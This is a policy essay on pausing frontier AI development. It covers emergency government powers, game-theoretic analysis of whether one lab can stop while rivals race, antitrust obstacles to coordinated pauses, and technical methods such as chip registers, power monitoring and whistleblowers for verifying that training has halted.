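Knowing when to intervene is a bigger problem. The June decision apparently began with a report from another company, and no formal test supported it. OpenAI has proposed that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, evaluate every frontier model before release. Under this plan, CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a rule would be limited by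 the agency's staff and tools. Outside evaluators, which Anthropic has proposed, would help, but someone in government would still have to understand their results well enough to disagree with the company.

Officials could also abuse the power. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give only one political party early access to a new model, or favour a company in which the president's family had invested. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that officials could extract concessions from companies, including control over what their models may output. These dangers are serious but are a poor argument against legislation, because the administration has already restricted models without any law designed for the purpose. A law that provided for published reasons, time limits and a right to go to court would make abuse harder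 than it is now.

A law can take years to implement after Congress passes it. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. An emergency power avoids some of this delay because officials can use it before they finish writing detailed rules.

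Large companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The proposal's spending and revenue thresholds would spare small competitors, which weakens that charge. It is more likely that the few companies able to build frontier models would supply most of the experts who write the tests, and so would define what counts as dangerous.

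Courts may limit all of these powers, especially for open-weight models. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulate these models. It is also unclear whether publishing weights is a form of speech. Vagle (2026) recommends in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system include constitutional protections for speech, however the courts decide that question. The legal uncertainty matters most for open-weight models because a government that loses in court cannot undo the release once the weights are public.

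## Whether a company can stop while its rivals continue

Until Congress passes a law that can stop every developer, an American company that halts for safety reasons cannot be sure its rivals will halt too. Anthropic gave this as its main reason for dropping its pause commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued in its new policy that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

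The argument against a company stopping alone has three premises: rivals are close behind, a halt would let them take the lead, and the world is safer with the more careful company in front.

### How close the rivals are

In the November passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Dario Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The UK AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between closed and open-weight models had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026.

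The first premise is therefore true, especially among American companies. But some rivals are close partly because they copy the leader's models. Meserole says distillation by Chinese developers has helped narrow the gap. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. If the leader stopped releasing models, rivals that copy them would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

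### Whether a halt loses the lead

A company that is three months ahead and stops for six weeks is still six weeks ahead. It may lose much less than six weeks if its researchers keep working, which is why the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's pretraining delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. OpenAI halted much of its work on Astra in August and still released the model in early September.

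The second premise doesn't apply to halts like these, but it does apply to a halt of six months or more on all frontier training, which a company might need if it had a dangerous model and didn't know how to make it safe.

### Whether a lead buys safety

A lead makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks researchers can learn much from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, the American lead over China would cover between a quarter and all of that time. A three-month lead over another American company would cover a quarter at most.

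Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than any lead over a rival would last. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

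Amodei acknowledges that a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. The competition-law researcher Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that each developer might believe it is more careful than all the others and conclude that it should keep going, though at most one of them can be right.

Anthropic's argument is a strong reason for a company not to halt for long on its own if its rivals are close, careless and able to advance without copying it. It is a weak reason to refuse a halt of a few weeks, and no reason to refuse one that rivals would join.

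### Two races with different incentives

Suppose Tarn and one rival, Corrie, must each decide whether to stop. They share a market worth €8 billion. If both stop or both continue, each gets half, but if only one continues, it gets the whole market. If either continues, there may be a disaster, and each company puts its own share of the expected harm at €3 billion. The risk is the same whether one or both continue, because one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster. Each cell gives Tarn's result first and then Corrie's, in billions of euros.

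| | Corrie stops | Corrie continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarn stops | 4, 4 | −3, 5 |
| Tarn continues | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

If Corrie stops, Tarn gets 5 by continuing and 4 by stopping. If Corrie continues, Tarn gets 1 by continuing and −3 by stopping. Tarn does better by continuing in both cases, and the same is true for Corrie, so both continue and get 1 each, when they could have had 4 each by stopping. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios called the AI companies' situation.

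Now suppose each company counts the expected harm as €6 billion, and nothing else changes.

| | Corrie stops | Corrie continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tarn stops | 4, 4 | −6, 2 |
| Tarn continues | 2, −6 | −2, −2 |

Tarn now prefers to stop if it is sure that Corrie will stop, because 4 is more than 2, and to continue if it is sure that Corrie will continue. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

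How sure does Tarn need to be? If p is the probability that Corrie stops, Tarn can expect 4p − 6(1 − p) from stopping and 2p − 2(1 − p) from continuing. Stopping is better when p is above two-thirds. For any expected harm H, in billions, the condition is

p > 4 / H

The worse the disaster, the less sure Tarn needs to be that Corrie would also stop. If H were €40 billion, Tarn should stop even if the chance of Corrie stopping were only a little over 10 percent. If H were €3 billion, no probability would be high enough to justify stopping.

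A promise to stop if the other company stops works in the assurance game because neither company has a reason to break it. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tarn would gain €1 billion by breaking its promise once Corrie had stopped. Corrie knows this, so it can't rely on the promise unless someone enforces it. Trust is harder in either game when there are several rivals. If Tarn had four rivals, each with an independent 90 percent chance of stopping, there would be only a 66 percent chance that all four would stop.

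Both tables assume that the danger is no smaller if only one company stops. If each company that continued added its own €6 billion of expected harm, Tarn would do better by stopping, whatever Corrie did.

It isn't clear whether real AI companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too, which fits an assurance game. But it also described a prisoner's dilemma when it called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a company that continued while others paused could inherit the lead. The answer depends largely on how much of the harm a company's leaders count. Leaders who consider only their shareholders' losses are more likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma.

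### More racers, and better-informed ones

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between companies. Each company has a random level of ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.4 has a 60 percent chance of causing one. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how bad a company considers a rival's safe success. At an enmity of 1, the company considers it as bad as a disaster.

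In the paper's model, adding teams or enmity can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. The following figures come from solving the model with enmity set to 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any abilities | Chance of disaster if every team knows all abilities |
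| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

When every team knows the others' abilities, the leader can take precautions only up to its lead divided by the enmity. Any more would tempt the second team to cut its precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes precautions of 0.2. Halving the enmity would let the leader double its precautions.

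This is a reason for companies not to advertise how close the race is, but it doesn't count against letting them check whether a rival has halted, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements. The model also assumes one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months and can respond to what their rivals did last time.

### Changing the payoffs

Companies have already made some conditional promises, including two in Appendix A of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the charter doesn't define a safety-conscious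 project or what counts as close. A rival that can't tell when OpenAI would stop has little reason to rely on the promise.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company has reason to stop only if something makes continuing more expensive. A charge of more than €1 billion on any company that continued would turn the game in the first table into an assurance game. A charge of more than €4 billion would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival did. The charge could come from courts, insurers, customers or a legislature.

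Liability makes a company count harm to other people as its own. If court rulings raised the harm that Tarn and Corrie counted from €3 billion to €6 billion, they would move from the first table to the second. But a court can't collect more than a company is worth, and after the worst disasters there might be nobody left to sue. As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that the same conduct could have caused. Under this rule, the Hugging Face breach might have been very expensive for OpenAI even though it did little damage.

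Compulsory insurance would make the company pay before anything went wrong, and an insurer could charge less for a model whose developer had agreed to halt under stated conditions. Insurers would struggle to set the price because they have no record of AI catastrophes. Nuclear power had a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry insurance, but the law caps their liability because private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. A similar cap for AI would weaken developers' incentive to prevent the worst disasters.

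Customers and recruits can also put pressure on companies. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may work well for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a risk assessment. A halt is different because it withholds the product customers want, which gives those who need the strongest model a reason to buy from a rival that kept going.

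A law requiring every company to stop would be the most reliable remedy, because Tarn would no longer have to guess what Corrie would do. But it would apply only in the country that passed it, unless other countries passed similar laws.

### A joint pause agreed in advance

Without a law, companies could agree on the conditions for a halt before any of them needed one. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme with five steps:

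1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model, stops developing and deploying similar ones, and doesn't publish related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

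The scheme's main advantage is that a company that finds a danger doesn't fall behind by admitting it. But a company in third place could deliberately fail its own test to make the leaders stop, so someone independent has to run the tests. The developers would also have to agree on which models are "similar".

The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That shows wide support for the second step, but the survey question didn't mention rivals, so the result is weak evidence about the third.

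Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses how American competition law would treat each.

| Version | How it works | Legal risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The companies sign a contract with one another | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor, whose findings trigger the pauses | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still restricts another's output |
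| Legal requirement | The law orders companies to pause | None |

The least risky version that companies could adopt by themselves is also the one that does least to reassure a rival.

### Why competition law gets in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them, and agreements to limit output are usually among these. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop making new products. Felstead points out that whatever makes a pause effective, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, also helps to prove that an agreement exists.

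Even a court willing to weigh the benefits might not accept safety as one of them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the people at risk are mostly not their customers. But the companies could spend years in court finding out, and would have to pay triple damages if they lost.

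Officials have done little to reassure them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In April 2026 the department's acting competition chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted to make sure that AI companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

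A U.S. Senate bill would remove much of the legal risk. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI solely to reduce certain security risks. These include help with weapons, loss of human control, and self-improvement that could lead to either. The companies would first have to notify the Justice Department, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. If sued, they would have to prove they had acted in good faith and for that purpose alone. The attorney general could still ask a court to block a pause that was likely to increase the overall risk.

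The exclusive-purpose requirement could be hard to meet. When OpenAI was discussing a joint pause in September, it was also so short of computing power that it had turned away new customers. A court might ask whether saving computing power was more than "an insubstantial part" of the reason. The bill makes the companies' notices secret and doesn't require the companies to say what would end a pause, so the public might never learn that they had agreed to halt, or on what terms they would restart. Congress also can't exempt the companies from European competition law.

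Still, the bill would help in both of the games above. In an assurance game, the companies could talk openly about what they would do. In a prisoner's dilemma, they could sign a contract with penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

It is hard to know how much competition law is holding the companies back. The Just Security article calls it a central factor, but its authors had worked on a legislative proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. A company unsure of its legal position could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, although a reply often takes months.

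### Anthropic's June call and "Pacing the Frontier"

In its June essay, Anthropic said it wanted the world "to have the option" to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, though it did not propose an immediate pause. It promised to help build the systems needed to make a pause possible. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It thought a company could pause alone immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would mainly change which company was ahead.

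The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* called the proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". Anthropic agreed it would be difficult. Its precedent was the treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, but it noted that such arrangements took decades to build and that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

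On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI research could soon accelerate beyond human control, and that competitive pressure discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier", and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

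A copy of the list made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The signatories include:

- Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders;
- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen;
- Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao;
- Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

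Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that the letter had 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 10, 3 and 2 percent of their workforces as estimated from LinkedIn. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing, which matters because one frontier company that stays out can spoil a joint pause.

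### What the critics say

Some critics think that companies call for a slowdown to protect their own position. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before its June call, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A pause would let the leaders keep selling their existing models while challengers waited. Exempting the challengers would avoid that, but they could then catch up and become the new danger. The companies are also already influencing the rules, since Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the July statement. The suspicion is reasonable and is a good reason to let someone other than the leading companies decide when a pause begins and ends. But it doesn't show that the danger is invented, and many of the signatories would lose money if development slowed.

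The objection about China is strongest against a long pause. If American companies are 4 to 12 months ahead, they could all stop for two or three months and probably still lead, even if no Chinese developer joined them. A pause of several years would need China's agreement. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI and signed the statement, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because other countries would follow. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much less than an agreement to stop.

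Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, objected that the July statement was too mild. He disliked its opening, which says that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed", when many experts think AI could destroy civilisation. If experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, he wrote, someone would close it immediately. Mowshowitz replied that the vague wording was deliberate and had won signatures that a blunter text would have lost.

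The companies are asking the government to make them do what they could do themselves, which isn't hypocritical in a prisoner's dilemma. Tarn can sincerely want a law that stops both companies and still continue until the law exists. But this excuses a company only from steps that would put it at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic showed in September that some steps don't, when it committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. It has also said that it "would" pause if others did, and it could turn that statement into a promise that specifies which companies must stop, what evidence it would accept and how long it would wait. OpenAI could do the same, and neither would have to stop anything until the other did.

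## How outsiders could check that training has stopped

A promise to stop if rivals stop is worth little unless each company can find out whether the others have stopped. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to check and tested several in 2026. The methods work best for pretraining and much less well for RL training, research and internal use.

### What a large run leaves visible

Suppose Tarn has promised to halt all training but secretly starts a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Tarn's chips average 40 percent of that speed, the run needs:

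10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

That is 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At $25,000 each, the chips would cost more than $700 million. They would draw about 29 megawatts day and night, and exchange data constantly over very fast cables. Tarn would also need skilled staff, from a worldwide pool of perhaps tens of thousands of frontier researchers.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling much like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

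Even after inspectors find the building, Tarn could say that it uses the chips inside to answer customers' questions, which a halt on training would allow. Inspectors therefore have to find all the chips and also establish how Tarn uses them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks that could do both: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If three layers each had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing Tarn's run, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 88 percent. But even perfect monitoring of Tarn's known sites would not reveal training at a secret one.

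### Chip registers and site inspections

A chip register records who owns each chip and where it is. Tracking new chips is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which is more than 30 times as many as Tarn needs.

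Future chips could also prove roughly where they are. A trusted server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two milliseconds must come from less than 300 kilometres away. This would work only if most chips had the feature.

Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and confirm that machines are off. A complete shutdown is the easiest halt to verify because the operator can cut the power to a whole site, but it also stops permitted work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many of the ideal technical checks were not yet feasible, but that physical access could often take their place.

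*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes precedents for inspection. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, though none has done so.

### Records of chip activity

An inspector can't tell what a running chip is computing by looking at it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep a record:

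1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a short digital fingerprint of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read the fingerprints.
4. The developer must produce a transcript that explains each fingerprint. If it can't, or if the transcript shows a banned run, the inspectors have caught it.

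Inspectors need to examine surprisingly few chips. After 30 days, 95 percent of the chips in Tarn's secret run would hold at least one fingerprint. If Tarn owns 100,000 chips and uses 29,000 of them for the run, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips expose it is:

1 − (1 − 0.29 × 0.95)ⁿ

Examining eight chips gives inspectors a 92 percent chance of detecting the run. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would need to examine about 240 for a 90 percent chance. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with ten million chips. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

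The scheme covers only chips that inspectors know about, and many older chips lack the security features it needs. In 2025 Baker and colleagues saw unsolved technical problems with on-chip checks, including the risk that a country would not trust chips from a foreign supplier.

Several teams have tested whether a chip's physical behaviour reveals training. During training, the chip regularly pauses its other work to update the model, which changes its power use in a recognisable way. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. They identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy on nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when training was disguised in the ways that were hardest to detect. A data-centre owner could also falsify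 the readings unless the chips were tamper-proof.

Inspectors can check for training with their own sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip and distinguished training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. Their improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a test for the weight update raised that to at least 98 percent.

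Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 bursts of hidden training in one test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records the permitted work, the monitor can learn to treat training as normal and later miss it without any sign of trouble.

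A single power meter for a whole data centre would be simpler to install than thousands of probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and detected undisguised training in at least 96 percent of five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site. With a full day of readings, they detected at least 87 percent of the best-disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In small-scale tests, that disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing for the same result. The study had no measurements from a real data centre, and other computing with a similar rhythm of power use could also set off the alarm.

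### Re-running samples of training

Inspectors could also check a developer's account of its work by repeating the training between two saved versions of a model and seeing whether the result matches the later version. This shows whether the declared work happened, but not whether the developer also did undeclared work.

A power meter can help limit how much undeclared work is possible. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden computing a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case it was 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity, which is possible because hidden work may use faster, less precise arithmetic. The figure fell to 5.9 percent when the verifier could re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions. If that figure applied to Tarn's 100,000 chips, Tarn could still hide the whole 10²⁶-operation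 training run in about 200 days.

Checking by re-running training is also still immature. *SciCheck* (2026) cites research in which attackers produced false training logs that passed such checks and cost less than honest training. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a newer version of the method, but on language models that are small by frontier standards, with 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model).

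### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Whistleblower programmes need no new technology and can cover sites that inspectors don't know about. They work better when more people know the secret. If 200 people knew about Tarn's run and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. With 20 people it would be 18 percent. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

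Rewards could raise those odds. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under an international agreement, countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Interviews could draw information from people who might never volunteer it, but a loyal employee could lie.

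Intelligence agencies can look for unusual chip purchases, hiring and communications without the suspect's permission. They already monitor compliance with arms control agreements, and treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. But an agency may be unable to show other countries its evidence without revealing how it got it.

### If Tarn splits the run or becomes more efficient

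Tarn could make its run harder to find by slowing it down or spreading it across sites. The table is based on the assumption that splitting the run this way wastes half of the computing power.

| Version of the run | Chips | Sites | Power per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case, 100 days | 29,000 | 1 | 29 MW |
| Lasts a year | 7,900 | 1 | 8 MW |
| Training methods become twice as efficient | 14,500 | 1 | 14 MW |
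| Split across sites | 58,000 | 58 | 1 MW |
| Split, with methods twice as efficient | 29,000 | 29 | 1 MW |

The year-long run and both split runs fall below the 10 megawatts that satellites can reliably spot. But a longer run gives whistleblowers more time, and a split run needs more chips, so a register has a better chance of exposing it. This is a good reason to combine methods.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled training runs split across several sites and concluded that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training while keeping each site too small to register. The cost rises steeply for the largest runs. The biggest published run of this kind was about 1/200 the size of Tarn's, so the conclusion for frontier models is an extrapolation. Rahman thinks that chip registers, whistleblowers, surprise inspections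 and ordinary intelligence work could together close this loophole, but that monitoring internet traffic probably wouldn't help.

Better training methods are a more lasting problem. Rahman uses an estimate that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, Tarn's 100-day run would need fewer than 10,000 chips within a year. If an international agreement slowed the improvement to 50 percent a year, as Rahman assumes, reaching that point would take about two and a half years.

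### Halts that are hard to check

Small experiments are very hard to detect. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Enforcing a halt on research into better algorithms would therefore depend heavily on people reporting violations. Inspectors could also catch the research later, when a developer used its results, because many ideas need large-scale tests. They could review the code for training on monitored chips and look for undeclared methods.

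RL training is hard to check because, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), it spends most of its time generating outputs, as a model also does when serving customers. Gargiulo and Kulp's training recordings all contained at least one update within five seconds. An RL run may go much longer between updates, so their accuracy might not carry over to RL. Even with power sensors in OpenAI's data centres, outsiders might therefore have struggled to confirm its two-week RL pause.

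Internal use of a finished model can look identical to customer use. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, someone would have to see what staff asked the new model to do. Scher suggests that software could scan all requests and answers for banned research, as companies already do for misuse. Companies could add another banned subject fairly easily, but it would be harder to prove to outsiders that the scan covered every copy of the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a developer can also spread use over many sites too small to attract attention.

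### One company, one country or rival states

Checking one company is the easiest task, because its main sites are known, its employees can talk, and a government can demand records. The outside assessors whom OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to admit could compare the list of running jobs with what the company had announced. The company might still rent chips elsewhere, so cloud providers would have to check what their customers were doing. They are well placed to do this because customers don't control the underlying hardware.

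To check every company in a country, a government would also need a chip register, since a developer it had never heard of could be training a model. Several companies could also each contribute so few chips to a joint run that inspecting any one company would reveal little. Shavit proposes sampling all the companies' chips as though they had a single owner.

When a halt applies to rival states, a government that should enforce it may be breaking it. The government can hide a data centre, threaten whistleblowers and tamper with chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that both sides could trust to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster, but the device is only a schematic design so far.

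*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would put chips in monitored sites and let countries keep running existing AI services there. Inspectors would re-run declared work and could limit the speed of connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running existing services does. Countries would have a reason to join because they could keep using their chips as long as inspectors can verify that the use is permitted.

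Such an agreement might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival has to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends that to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest an agreement should limit new chips as well as training.

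### Secrecy, cost and surveillance

Developers fear that inspectors will leak their models or methods. Shavit's fingerprints reveal nothing useful by themselves, and inspectors could examine chips at a neutral site after the developer had removed the stored data. Sensors pose a greater risk, because researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the structure of AI models and even users' text. A slow meter for the whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on each chip. In a simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, two readings a second were enough to detect training.

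A few hundred inspectors' salaries are small compared with the $700 million that Tarn's chips would cost, so the cost of inspectors is a weak objection for the largest runs. False alarms could cost more. If 1,000 sites each had a meter with a 0.1 percent daily false-alarm rate, inspectors would have to investigate a compliant site about once a day.

The most serious objection to these checks is the surveillance they could involve. Some of Scher's 28 possible checks would put monitoring software on researchers' computers or make researchers take lie-detector tests, which are unreliable. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to organisations using thousands of chips for months, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

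That limit protects universities and individuals now, but it gets harder to keep as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needs 10,000 chips today will need only 100 in about four years. If efficiency grows by 50 percent a year, the same drop will take about eleven years. Governments may therefore have to either restrict research into better training methods, which is intrusive to check, or eventually monitor much smaller groups of chips.
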